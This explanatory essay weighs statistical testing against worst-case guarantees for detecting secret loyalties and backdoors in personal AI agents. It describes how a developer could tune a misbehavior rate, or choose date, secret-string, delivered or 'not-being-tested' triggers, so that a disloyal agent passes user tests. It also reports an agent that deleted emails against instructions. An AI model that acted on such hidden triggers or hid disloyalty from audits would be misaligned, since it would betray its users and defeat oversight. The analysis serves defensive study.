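# Average-Usage Assurance and Worst-Case Guarantees for a Personal AI Agent

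## What do the two claims say?

A personal AI agent is a program that acts for one person and has access to that person's mail, files, accounts or money. Like a chatbot, it runs on a large language model, but it carries out tasks instead of only returning text. The user gives it a goal and sees few of the steps it takes. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) describes how an agent can search booking sites, compare prices against what it has learned of the user's tastes and willingness to pay, and buy a trip with stored payment details.

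Companies with their own interests build most of these agents, so a user has reason to ask whether the agent works for them or secretly for its developer. One possible answer is statistical, that on the tasks this user actually gives the agent, betrayals are rarer than some stated rate. The other is a guarantee that no input from some stated set leads to a betrayal. People mostly accept the statistical answer for ordinary software faults. The dispute is whether they still should when the developer may have introduced the fault deliberately.

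### The agent and the people behind it

The most prominent open-source agent of 2026 is OpenClaw, which appeared in November 2025 and has also been called Clawd, Clawdbot and Moltbot. It runs on the owner's machine, takes instructions through messaging apps such as Telegram, and connects to email and financial platforms. According to OpenClaw's security documentation, the assistant can run arbitrary commands on the computer, read and write files, use the network, and message anyone if the owner gives it access to WhatsApp. In a single-owner setup, it runs commands without asking for approval unless the owner changes the default. Users' requests are often ordinary. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) gives the example of a user asking for a refrigerator that suits a small apartment and a given budget.

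"Developer" here means both whoever trained the model and whoever built the agent around it, because either could shape the agent's hidden behavior. Anyone can read OpenClaw's code, but the model inside it comes from another company; *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) names Claude and Gemini as typical choices. Reading the code would not tell a user what training put into the model. The company that runs an agent may also sell goods through it. For example, Amazon's Alexa for Shopping recommends and buys goods based on a customer's shopping history. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that users do not learn how the agent weighs Amazon's products against alternatives.

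A disloyal act is one that serves someone else's interest at the user's expense and without the user's knowledge. For example, a travel agent program acts disloyally if it books an expensive affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper, better-reviewed ones. If it had disclosed the affiliation and the user had booked anyway, the user might have made a poor choice, but the act would not be disloyal in this sense. Consumer Reports' *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* expresses much the same idea when it describes an agent that would resist "hidden kickbacks".

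Some other terms come from computer security. A trigger is the condition under which a hidden behavior appears, such as a phrase in an email, a date, or a bank balance above some amount. A backdoor is a planted change that makes a model behave differently when its trigger is present and normally otherwise. A secret loyalty is an undisclosed, deliberately installed tendency to advance the interests of a particular actor, called the favored party. Backdoors and secret loyalties overlap, and *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) places them on a spectrum. At the backdoor end, the trigger and the action are fixed, and toward the other end the model has more room to use its own judgment.

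The definition depends on whether the behavior is deliberate, which can be hard to establish. In July 2025, Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, was found to consult Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called the behavior unintended and traced it to information the model had about its origins. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* uses the case to illustrate what favoritism would look like in a deployed system, "deliberate or not". If xAI's account is right, the behavior was not a secret loyalty, because it was not deliberate.

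A black-box test uses only the model's inputs and outputs. The user gives the agent tasks and looks at what it does. This is almost the only kind of test a private person can perform on a model that runs on a company's servers.

### The average-usage claim

Suppose a user gives an agent 20 tasks a day for five years, or 36,500 tasks in total. Most are routine, such as sorting the mail, finding a file, or moving a dentist's appointment. Some involve a purchase, and perhaps one involves a mortgage. The user does not know whether the agent secretly favors its developer.

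The user's usage distribution, written D, is how often each kind of task and input occurs when this person runs the agent. "Input" has to mean everything the agent reads in the course of a task, including the emails and web pages it opens, since any of that text can change what it does. The average-usage claim is then

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[\text{disloyal act on } x] \le \varepsilon, \quad \text{with confidence } 1-\delta.$$

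The rate ε is the largest share of this user's tasks on which a disloyal act may occur. The number δ is the chance that the tests come out well by luck even though the true rate is above ε.

Even a small rate can allow many disloyal acts over five years. With ε at 1 in 1,000, the claim allows an expected 36 or so. With ε at 1 in 36,500, the expected number is at most one, but if the tasks are independent and the true rate is exactly at the limit, the chance of at least one disloyal act is about 63%. For a 95% chance of five years without one, the rate has to fall to roughly 1 in 700,000, and supporting a rate that low takes a very large number of clean tests. The claim also doesn't account for stakes, meaning how much the user can lose on a task if the agent acts disloyally, so a steered refrigerator purchase counts the same as a steered mortgage.

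*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) defines almost exactly this for agent safety in general. Given a probability distribution over possible inputs, an agent is (ε, h)-safe if the inputs that lead it to a dangerous request within h steps have a total probability below ε. The paper leaves open what counts as dangerous, and notes that Alice may consider a program safe if it damages Bob but not her. This is useful here because the user may fear what the developer considers harmless. The definition doesn't fit perfectly, though, because the formalism classifies a program as either dangerous or not, whereas booking the same hotel can be loyal or disloyal depending on what the user asked for.

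D is specific to one person, and it will change over five years as that person changes jobs or banks. More awkwardly, outsiders can change it too, because anyone who emails the user adds to what the agent reads. A test on last month's tasks supports a claim about last month's D, but the user needs the claim to hold for next year's.

### The worst-case claim

The other claim has no rate in it:

$$\text{for every } x \in S, \text{ no disloyal act on } x.$$

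Language models generate text partly at random, so the same input can produce different actions on different runs. One can treat the random draws as extra digits at the end of the input, as Franco and Gershenson do. "No disloyal act on x" then means that the agent commits no disloyal act on input x, whatever the random draws are.

The worst-case guarantee depends almost entirely on the choice of S. The most ambitious choice is every possible input, meaning every string of text that fits into the model. Franco and Gershenson ask the reader to imagine a prompt of about 100,000 seemingly random characters that makes an agent extremely dangerous. Such a string could exist for any present agent, and it would refute the guarantee for all inputs even though no user would ever type it. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026), a paper on how to define general intelligence, makes the more general observation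 that adding one adversarially chosen task to a set lowers any worst-case score to the score on that task. The paper concerns competence, but the point also applies to loyalty. Because a single string can refute the guarantee, a test that only runs the agent would have to try every possible input to establish it.

The claim is much better if S includes only the inputs that the agent can meet, but this restriction excludes fewer inputs than one might hope. OpenClaw's documentation warns that even if only the owner can message the agent, hostile instructions can still reach it in search results, web pages, emails and attachments. Anyone who knows the user's email address can put almost any text in front of the agent. The 100,000 random characters will never turn up by accident, but a developer who had planted them as a trigger could email them to the user. A trigger that an outsider can place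 in what the agent reads is called a delivered trigger. Because of delivered triggers, S must still include many inputs that the agent is unlikely to meet.

The user has some control over which inputs are in S. By default, OpenClaw doesn't process direct messages from an unknown sender until the user approves that sender, and the user can also turn off web browsing. Steps like these remove inputs from S but provide no new information about the model.

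One can also define S by how hard inputs are to construct. Franco and Gershenson suggest that an agent is safe to degree k if every dangerous input is hard to construct, where the difficulty is the length of the shortest program that prints the input plus the logarithm of its running time. S then contains all the inputs that are easy enough to make. This seems reasonable against an attacker who has to search for a weakness, although they admit that the number of candidates to check grows exponentially with k. It looks much weaker against a disloyal developer, who can choose a secret password as the trigger and so has nothing to search for. A random password of 20 letters and digits carries about 119 bits, so an agent that misbehaves only on that password could count as safe for k up to 100 or so.

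A narrow choice of S includes only the inputs to which D gives positive probability. The worst-case claim then amounts to the average-usage claim with ε set to zero. So the two sides disagree about whether a small ε is close enough to zero and, separately, about whether inputs that D leaves out or barely includes should count at all.

### Incompetence and disloyalty

In February 2026 a security researcher at Meta reported that her OpenClaw agent had deleted emails from her inbox, although she had told it to recommend deletions and wait for her approval. The agent did harm and ignored an instruction, but nobody gained from it, so this was incompetence rather than disloyalty. Incompetent errors can be concentrated in certain cases (an agent might botch every email in Hungarian), but they occur regardless of whose interests they hurt. Disloyalty is different because someone chooses where it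 occurs in order to benefit from it.

A single act often won't show whether an agent is clumsy or disloyal, but a pattern of acts can. Suppose the user in the example books a hotel once a month, 60 bookings in all, and overpays on six. A clumsy agent would overpay at whichever hotels happened to come up, while a disloyal agent would send all six bookings to the developer's partner. Six disloyal acts in 36,500 tasks is about 1 in 6,000, so the disloyal agent still satisfies an average-usage claim with ε set at 1 in 1,000.

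*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a "naïve" argument for safety, which assumes that a bad AI has a fixed chance, such as 1%, of misbehaving on each input, independently of all the others. This is a fair first model of incompetence but a poor model of deliberate misbehavior, and the paper gives examples that predate AI agents. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and switch to a low-emission mode during it. HP printers accepted other makers' ink cartridges during testing and began to reject them after a firmware update, with a delay of several months built in to make detection less likely. An agent with a six-month delay would complete about 3,650 of the user's tasks before misbehaving. Kovařík and colleagues add that a strategic AI might prefer misbehavior that could pass for an honest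 mistake, in which case even the bad acts that the user notices would look like incompetence.

### Who holds which view

No one seems to argue outright for the average-usage view as a claim about the loyalty of personal agents, but it is implicit in how people test agents. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) compares a consumer agent named Fo with OpenClaw by running both on the same set tasks in a simulated world and grading the results. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends running an agent 10 to 50 times on a fixed task and requiring a minimum success rate, which rises to 100% where safety is critical. Even a 100% success rate covers only runs of the chosen task and leaves other inputs untested. These tests are meant to measure competence, and they are sensible for that purpose.

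The view's best short defense comes from Franco and Gershenson, who see little to gain in worrying about "dangers that we will never see in practice". By their reasoning, the user in the example lives through 36,500 tasks and no others, so if the agent serves them on each one, a betrayal that some other input would have triggered has not harmed them. This argument is strong, at least if loyalty depends on what the agent does and not on what it would have done in other circumstances. But Franco and Gershenson withdraw it almost immediately for malicious actors, writing that the measure is useless against them.

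Worst-case thinking has open advocates, though most are concerned with larger disasters than a fraudulent hotel booking. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) maintains that mainstream evaluation reports average performance while alignment research has to bound the worst outcomes, because an excellent average can hide rare, severe failures. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) considers a comparison with Quicksort, a sorting method that programmers use despite its slow worst case because real lists seldom produce it. The paper rejects the comparison for highly capable AI, partly because a single failure could be catastrophic. That reason is weaker for a personal agent, but there is another reason to reject the comparison, since it assumes that nobody chooses the list maliciously.

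The worst-case claim is that a developer who plants a disloyalty also chooses where it appears, and will choose somewhere the user's ordinary tasks do not reach until the betrayal is worth something. The user would therefore see a clean record on ordinary tasks whether or not the agent was loyal. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* comes closest to this position, warning that secret loyalties are made to evade oversight. Yet the people who worry most about secret loyalties do not ask for a guarantee on every input. The behavioral tests in *A research agenda for secret loyalties* start from a list of likely favored parties and put the model in situations where those parties have something at stake, with matched controls for comparison. These tests still sample tasks, but they weight them by who stands to gain rather than by how often the user performs them.

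## How much can a user learn by testing an agent on their own usage?

An agent that often cheats its user will also cheat in tests, so long as the tests come from the same mix of tasks as the real use. This is most of the argument for average-usage assurance, and it is a good one. A disloyal act that happens often enough to do the user a lot of harm has many chances to show up in a long test. The user can run such a test without knowing whom the agent favors or how the model works inside, provided they have enough tasks like their own and the patience to check the results.

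The trouble is the length of the test, which has to be greater than most people would guess.

### What a clean record rules out

Let p be the probability of a disloyal act on a task drawn from the usage distribution D. If the user runs n independent test tasks, the chance that all of them come out clean is (1 − p)^n. (They do have to be independent. A thousand rewordings of the same 20 tasks are closer to 20 tests than to a thousand.) When p is large, a long clean record is very unlikely, so a user who has one can rule large values of p out. By convention, statisticians rule out every p that would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest p that survives satisfies

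$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, which gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

This is the rule of three, under which n clean tests give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the rate. It is best known from medicine, where people often have to judge the risk of something that has not yet happened. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) lists a surgeon with a perfect record and an airline without a fatality among the standard examples. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require drug companies to use the rule for side effects that no trial participant suffered.

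The user from the previous section gives the agent 36,500 tasks over five years. If they first run 1,000 tests, 50 days' worth of tasks, and see no disloyal acts, the upper bound on p is 3 in 1,000. At that rate, five years of use would contain about 110 disloyal acts. To lower the bound to one expected act in five years, the user needs 3 × 36,500 = 109,500 clean tests, or fifteen years' worth of tasks. To lower it to 1 in 700,000, a rate that gives a 95% chance of five clean years, they need about 2.1 million.

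A user can catch a disloyal agent with far fewer tests by testing the right kind of task. The agent in the previous section overpaid on about 1 task in 6,000, so a user would need about 18,000 tests drawn from D for a 95% chance of catching it. But it overpaid on one hotel booking in ten, so 29 test bookings would give the same chance. Drug-safety analysts also apply the rule of three to subgroups, for instance to bound the rate of a side effect among patients of a certain age. This works only if the user picks the right subgroup. If the agent cheats only on bookings in cities where the developer's partner has empty rooms, 29 bookings elsewhere will not reveal it.

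### The chance of a clean future

A bound on the rate is a slightly odd thing to give someone who wants to know whether the next five years will go well. To get a probability for that, one has to say what the user believed before testing. Suppose they had no idea and considered every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After n clean tests, the plausibility of each p is proportional to (1 − p)^n, and the chance that the next N uses are clean as well is

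$$\frac{\int_0^1 (1-p)^{n+N}\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^{n}\,dp} = \frac{n+1}{n+N+1}.$$

After n = 1,000 clean tests, the chance of N = 36,500 uses without a failure is 2.7%. With as many tests as uses it is about 50%, and the 109,500 tests from the rule of three raise it to 75%. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) derive the equivalent result for software that runs continuously. After a clean run of length t₀, the chance of a further clean run of length t is t₀/(t₀ + t), so the software has a 50% chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has.

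The figure of 2.7% is too pessimistic for most real agents because it starts from a uniform prior, a strange belief that gives a 50% chance that the agent betrays its user on more than half of all tasks. Winkler and colleagues object to the uniform prior in medicine on the same grounds. They consider a new contrast agent (a substance given to patients before a scan) that caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 1.8% on the risk. Starting from the older contrast agent's known risk of 0.15%, with a reasonable spread around it, lowers that limit to 0.11%. So a user with good reason to trust the developer can conclude much more from the same 1,000 tests than a user without one, but the trusting user had most of that confidence before the tests. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about software. Someone who needs a median time to failure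 of a million hours, but will test for only a thousand, must essentially believe the million-hour figure before testing starts.

A uniform prior also gives no weight to the possibility that the agent is loyal, with p exactly zero. Suppose the user is 90% sure the agent is loyal, and thinks that if it is disloyal then every rate is equally likely. After 1,000 clean tests they should be 99.99% sure. This result depends on the assumption that a disloyal agent would usually act against the user often. If it would instead do so on 1 task in 10,000, it would pass the same tests about 90% of the time, and the user's confidence should rise only from 90% to 90.9%. How much the user learns from testing therefore depends almost entirely on the rate that a disloyal developer would pick.

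### When the developer picks the rate

Suppose the developer knows that the user will run n tests and then N real tasks, and wants the agent to pass the tests and strike at least once afterwards. Suppose also that the agent can't tell tests from use. On every task it commits a disloyal act with probability p, as if it flipped a weighted coin, and the developer's only decision is the value of p. The chance of success is

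$$(1-p)^n\left(1-(1-p)^N\right).$$

The first factor is the chance of passing and the second is the chance of striking. If p is too high the agent fails the tests, and if it is too low the agent never gets around to a betrayal. To find the best value, write n = kN and let q stand for (1 − p)^N. The chance becomes q^k(1 − q), which is largest at q = k/(k + 1), where it equals

$$\frac{k^k}{(k+1)^{k+1}}.$$

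For a user with 36,500 tasks ahead of them, the numbers come out as follows.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on expected disloyal acts (rule of three) | Chance of five clean years (uniform prior) | Developer's best rate | Developer's best chance of passing and then striking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 110 | 2.7% | 1 in 10,000 | 88% |
| 36,500 | 3 | 50% | 1 in 53,000 | 25% |
| 109,500 | 1 | 75% | 1 in 127,000 | 10.5% |
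| 365,000 | 0.3 | 91% | 1 in 383,000 | 3.5% |

Against this developer, 1,000 tests are nearly useless. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the agent passes about 91% of the time and then commits between three and four disloyal acts on average over the five years. But the last column falls steadily as the number of tests grows, whatever the user's prior or the developer's character. With ten times as many tests as uses, no choice of p gives the developer more than a 3.5% chance of succeeding. This is probably the best argument for the average-usage side, because the limit holds even if the developer is malicious and chooses the frequency of disloyal acts cleverly.

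Small tests look more useful if the developer wants many disloyal acts rather than one. The expected number of acts that follow a passed test is Np(1 − p)^n, which peaks at roughly N/(2.7n) when p is about 1/n. After 1,000 tests, that peak is 13 acts in five years. An untested agent could steer every purchase the user makes, so even a modest test prevents cheating on that scale.

The developer may not mind a low rate, though, because it has many users. With a million users like this one and a rate of 1 in 10 million, the agents would commit about 3,650 disloyal acts over five years, while each user would have less than a 0.4% chance of suffering one. No individual's tests would find this. The average-usage view holds that no individual needs to find it, which seems right as far as that individual's own losses go.

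This calculation assumes that the behavior occurs at random, as if decided by a coin flip. It doesn't apply if a developer can make the behavior depend on what the agent reads, and so ensure that it never appears in the tests.

### Telephones and aircraft

To run tests of this kind, the user has to write down D, at least roughly. Telephone engineers had the same problem decades ago, and John Musa described their solution, the operational profile, in a 1993 *IEEE Software* article. Musa's slides (1999) define it as a "complete set of functions with probabilities of occurrence". In his example, 18% of a system's operations are answered voice calls for customers without a pager, 17% are unanswered voice calls for the same customers, and 15% are faxes. Testers then pick operations at these rates, so that failures occur in testing about as often as they would for customers.

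A personal agent's operational profile is harder to write. "Sort the mail" might be 30% of a user's tasks, but the agent's behavior can depend on any sentence in any of the emails, and no list of functions covers those sentences. The telephone engineers could get the profile wrong even with their simpler inputs. *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990), from Bell Labs, reports that a large system's reliability in a beta test differed from the prediction. The engineers had used an operational profile to drive their tests, and they attributed the difference to the beta users having a different profile.

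Testers can also ignore the usage profile and look for failures directly. In *Choosing a Testing Method to Deliver Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues compare this "debug testing" with tests that simulate usage, judging each by how reliable the program is after programmers fix every failure found. A user can't fix a disloyal model, so a test only helps them decide whether to keep the agent. Looking for betrayals may reveal one sooner than simulating usage would, but if it finds none, the user can't use that result to estimate how often the agent would betray them in ordinary tasks.

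Software engineers are often pessimistic about proving reliability by testing, largely because of aviation, where catastrophic failures must stay below about one in a billion hours of flight. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy would take an average of about 1.14 million years to produce a failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion. They also cite data on large programs in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running, even though nobody had tried to hide them.

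Less of this carries over to a personal agent than one might expect, because the user is asking for much lower reliability. One disloyal act in five years is about one in 44,000 hours. Butler and Finelli call anything from one failure in a thousand hours to one in ten million "moderate reliability", and a 95% chance of five years without a disloyal act also falls in that range. The agent also receives far fewer inputs. This user supplies 20 a day, while a flight-control program may take ten a second. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test takes a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years of testing shrink to about 32 years for a system that takes one input an hour, and to 16 days for one that takes an input a month. Their paper is about real-time control and excludes such systems, but a personal agent is much closer to them than to an autopilot.

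Later work is also less absolute than the word "infeasibility" suggests. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that one can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, denied that their earlier paper had set a fixed limit, although others often cite it for one (a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000). The limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone can pay for. They add that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible. The doubt is now whether one can trust the test setup, including how it identifies failures.

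### Forecasting from a small test

The rule of three uses only whether the agent behaved in each test. But a language model has some probability of misbehaving on every input, and that probability contains more information than whether the agent behaved once. If the probability is 1 in 100 on some task, that is a warning even if the agent behaved when the user tried it.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to predict behavior that a small test is unlikely to show. For each query they measure what they call the elicitation probability, the chance that the model's output on that query shows the behavior in question. They can often compute it from the probabilities that the model assigns to each successive word, and otherwise they run the query many times and count. Then they look at the tail, meaning the queries with the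 highest values. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score ψ = −log(−log p), because extreme-value theory (the statistics of maxima) suggests that for high scores

$$\log \Pr(\text{score} > \psi) \approx a\psi + b.$$

This is a straight line, so they fit it to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to scores that only one query in 10,000 or 90,000 would reach.

In the main experiment, a model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all seeking instructions for making it. Jones and colleagues used 100, 500 or 1,000 of these as the test to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, which represented deployment. Across two Claude models from 2024 and the base versions of both, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It underestimated the risk 34% of the time,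 while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores did so 72% of the time.

Another experiment is closer to an ordinary user's situation because its queries were job instructions rather than attacks. It used 100,000 sets of instructions, each assigning a model to a job such as sales or medical advice, and looked at whether the model chose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. Forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice were off by 0.05 on average. Jones and colleagues warn that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does when it is free to act.

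These results show that a test of 1,000 queries can contain information about a deployment of 90,000 that a count of failures would miss. A private user saves fewer runs than this suggests, though, because many commercial models don't reveal the probabilities of their outputs. When Jones and colleagues had to estimate these probabilities by repetition, they ran each query 100 times and sometimes 500. A thousand tasks at 100 runs each is 100,000 runs, nearly as many as the rule of three requires. They suggest reducing this number by stopping early on queries that look safe.

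The method can detect a planted behavior if the agent becomes slightly more likely to misbehave as inputs get closer to the bad ones. Suppose, however, that a trigger occurs on 1 task in 10,000, and that the agent acts disloyally 90% of the time when it occurs and one time in a billion otherwise. A test on 1,000 tasks has a 90% chance of containing no trigger. The ten highest elicitation probabilities will then all be around one in a billion, and extending a line through them will give a similar forecast for the next 10,000 tasks. The true maximum over those tasks is, more likely than not, 90%. The error comes from the missing trigger, not the fitting procedure. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small to capture the extreme tail, and someone who plants a sharp trigger creates such a tail deliberately.

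Littlewood and Strigini described the same problem in ordinary programs. An engineer can test a bridge with more than its normal traffic and infer something about how it will handle normal traffic, because more weight means more strain. Software usually has no equivalent of a heavier load. Its failures come from particular combinations of events, and an input can be safe even when a nearly identical one causes a failure.

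A language model may give more warning than an ordinary program. Training adjusts many parameters a little at a time, so an agent trained to favor one hotel chain when it sees a trigger might also favor that chain slightly without the trigger. This warning is unreliable, because a developer could also train the agent to behave well whenever the trigger is absent. The coin-flipping agent from the earlier calculation would be easier to catch with elicitation probabilities than by counting wrong bookings. If its randomness comes from the model's own output probabilities, every hotel task carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of the wrong booking. Someone who can read those probabilities might notice this on the first test, provided that an honest model would make that booking much less often.

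### What the argument assumes

Inferring a low rate of betrayal from a clean record assumes that the user can run enough tests, that they recognize a disloyal act when they see one, that the stakes are roughly even across tasks, and that the test tasks resemble the real ones.

Money is perhaps the smallest obstacle. If a test costs ten cents to run, 109,500 tests cost about $11,000, which is too much for one household but not for a consumer organization. Checking the results is a bigger obstacle, because at one minute per test it would take one person 1,825 hours, or most of a working year. Butler and Finelli noted that judging whether an answer is right can take much longer than producing it. Real use also counts as testing, and it comes from exactly the right distribution, but the user suffers the consequences of any failure it reveals. At 20 tasks a day, 109,500 tasks would also take fifteen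 years, during which the developer will replace the model many times. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a well-meant repair can introduce a new fault of any size, so regaining the old confidence after each change requires a fresh run of clean results. A new model requires a fresh run for the same reason.

Users could share the work, with 110 people running 1,000 tests each to reach the required number. But the result would apply to their average usage. Littlewood and Strigini note that the reliability people see varies considerably between users, and that there is no known way to convert a result from one setting into a prediction for another. If the agent cheats only customers with large savings, and only one of the 110 has them, the other 109 would mostly add successful tests that don't reveal the cheating.

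If the user notices only a fraction r of disloyal acts, a clean record means only that they noticed none, and the bound rises from 3/n to 3/(rn). A user who notices one in ten can conclude from 1,000 apparently clean tests that there will be no more than about 1,100 disloyal acts in five years. If r is zero, there is no bound. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers, who face the same problem, to ask how thoroughly a study looked for side effects before drawing conclusions from a report of none.

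If a user finds one overpriced hotel after thousands of good bookings, they still have to decide whether the agent was disloyal or made an honest mistake. Winkler and colleagues describe a similar problem with a newborn, the daughter of one of them, who was the first to test positive for a rare disorder in a screening program after about 13,000 correct negatives. If the test's false-alarm rate is set at the rule-of-three bound, the chance that she had the disorder is 1.8%. With their best estimate of the rate, it is 5.3%. Using the bound makes a real case look less likely. Likewise, a user who assumes the highest rate of honest mistakes that the record allows will be too quick to dismiss the first disloyal act as a mistake.

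The assumption of even stakes fails as soon as one task in the 36,500 is a mortgage.

Resemblance between tests and real use is the hardest of the four to secure. Butler and Finelli's formula assumes that the chance of failure per input stays constant over time. They warn that testing becomes even harder without this assumption, since the tester would have to put the system into the state it will be in at each later moment. A personal agent accumulates memory and gains access to more accounts, so the agent a user tests in its first week differs somewhat from the one that will handle their money three years later. Test accounts with invented emails and pretend money also differ from real ones. Jones and colleagues did not study any mismatch between test queries and real ones, but they hope that past usage will often be a fair sample of future usage. That hope is reasonable for accidental faults,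 but a developer who plants a behavior can choose a trigger that the tests leave out.

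## Where would a disloyal developer put the behavior?

The coin-flipping developer of the previous section chose only how often the agent would misbehave. A real developer can also choose the circumstances, taking into account how people are likely to test the agent. Much of that testing is easy to predict, since people try an agent for a few weeks before they trust it, they start with small sums, and hardly anyone rehearses a house purchase. The worst-case view rests mainly on the imbalance between a developer who picks the trigger with the user's tests in mind and a user who tests without knowing the trigger.

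Suppose a trigger turns up on a fraction t of test tasks and a fraction u of real ones, and the agent acts disloyally whenever it does. Over n tests and N real tasks, the chance that the agent passes and then strikes is

$$(1-t)^n\left(1-(1-u)^N\right).$$

If the user draws the tests from real usage, t equals u. The formula then reduces to the one for the coin-flipping agent, and enough tests defeat any choice the developer makes. But if the developer can find a trigger with t = 0 and u above zero, the first factor is 1 for every n, so the agent passes however many tests the user runs.

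### Five possible triggers

The table compares five triggers for the user from the earlier examples, who runs 1,000 tests and then gives the agent 36,500 tasks over five years. The assumed frequencies are one task in 20 for purchases and one in 36,500 for mortgages.

| Trigger | Chance of appearing in 1,000 tests | Chance of appearing in five years of use | Harm to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common topic, such as any purchase | Practically certain (about 50 times) | Practically certain (about 1,800 times) | Small each time, but it adds up |
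| A rare topic, such as a mortgage | 2.7% | 63% | Large, probably once |
| A future date or event | Zero, if the tests come first | Certain, if the user keeps the agent that long | Anything the agent can do from then on |
| A secret string of 20 random characters | Less than 1 in 10³² | Negligible by accident, near certain if someone delivers it | Anything the agent can do, at a moment someone else picks |
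| Signs that nobody is testing the agent | Low in artificial tests, high in tests that copy real use | Practically certain | Potentially the largest total, since every real task is exposed |

A common topic is a poor place for disloyal acts that are easy to recognize, because about 50 of them would turn up in the tests. But it suits a developer who wants a small gain from each user. For example, an agent that always picks the partner's hotel when two hotels are nearly equal does nothing that looks wrong in a single test. The user would have to compare many of its bookings with another agent's to see the pattern.

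If the behavior is hidden in a rare topic, such as a mortgage, the tests also still resemble real use. The only problem is that 1,000 tests are too few to cover that topic well. The user can make up for this by deliberately adding mortgage tasks, and can do the same for other occasions on which a household could lose a lot of money, since there are fairly few.

The other three triggers can break the assumption that tests resemble use. If the trigger is a future date, every test happens before that date, however faithfully the user copies their own tasks. A user who runs the agent on their own computer can set the clock forward, which would expose a simple date trigger, but an event such as a merger or an election is harder to fake convincingly. A developer who runs the model on its own servers hardly needs a date trigger, since it can replace the model on the day. The secret string is absent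 from both tests and ordinary use until someone adds it. Signs that nobody is testing the agent are by definition a difference between tests and use, so this trigger works better the more artificial the tests are.

### A trigger the user never meets

The average-usage side can reasonably reply that a secret string does the user no harm if it never reaches the agent. Franco and Gershenson made the same point about dangers that nobody sees in practice. The chance that a user accidentally types a particular string of 20 random characters in five years is about 1 in 10³¹. The developer also gains nothing from a trigger that never reaches the agent, so it would have no reason to plant one.

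This reply seems right for an agent that runs on its owner's machine and reads only what its owner types, but very few personal agents are like that. If the model runs on a company's servers, the company can add its own text to every request. If the agent reads mail and web pages, a developer can send it triggers through them, and can wait to do so until the tests are over, perhaps until the day the user connects a bank account.

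Personal agents already face hostile emails from outsiders, who have to persuade the agent to do something its developer trained it to refuse. With a delivered trigger, the developer has trained the agent to comply. The trigger text does not need to look like an instruction, so a filter that searches for suspicious instructions may miss it.

One can work out how much a delivery changes the user's usage distribution. Write D for the distribution before the email arrives and D′ for the one that includes it. For any agent,

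$$\Pr_{D'}[\text{disloyal act}] \le \Pr_{D}[\text{disloyal act}] + d(D, D'),$$

where d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of inputs. One extra email among 36,500 tasks moves the distribution by about 1 in 36,500. So an average-usage claim with ε at 1 in 1,000 would probably survive the attack. The user would have a true claim and an empty account. Only a much stricter ε, such as the 1 in 700,000 that gives a 95% chance of five clean years, is small enough for a single email to refute the claim, and tests drawn from D cannot establish that the claim holds for D′.

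### Encryption that fails on one message

Cryptographers had studied sabotaged encryption software for years, some under the name kleptography, and returned to the problem after Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013. In 2014 Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway proposed a definition of security against an attacker who secretly replaces the encryption algorithm with a different version. They required that the recipient always be able to decrypt the substitute's output correctly, reasoning that an attacker would avoid any failure that might reveal the substitution. Degabriele, Farshim and Poettering (2015), in *A More Cautious Approach to Security Against Mass Surveillance*, objected that an attacker has no reason to insist on a zero chance of detection when a negligible chance would do.

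In their counterexample, the substitute encrypts each message normally, then checks a condition that only the attacker can recognize, such as whether the message equals a secret string built into the code. If the condition holds, the substitute attaches the user's secret key to the output. Otherwise, it returns the output unchanged. If the secret string is 128 random bits long, a tester who tries q messages has at most a q in 2¹²⁸ chance of hitting it. A tester who tried a billion messages a second for a century would have about 1 chance in 10²⁰.

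Degabriele and colleagues showed that once the definition tolerates this tiny rate of failure, an attacker can subvert any encryption scheme, so no scheme can satisfy the definition. This is a precedent for the dispute about personal agents. A failure rate of almost zero looks the same as zero to someone who samples messages at random, but the whole guarantee depended on the difference because the attacker could choose the message.

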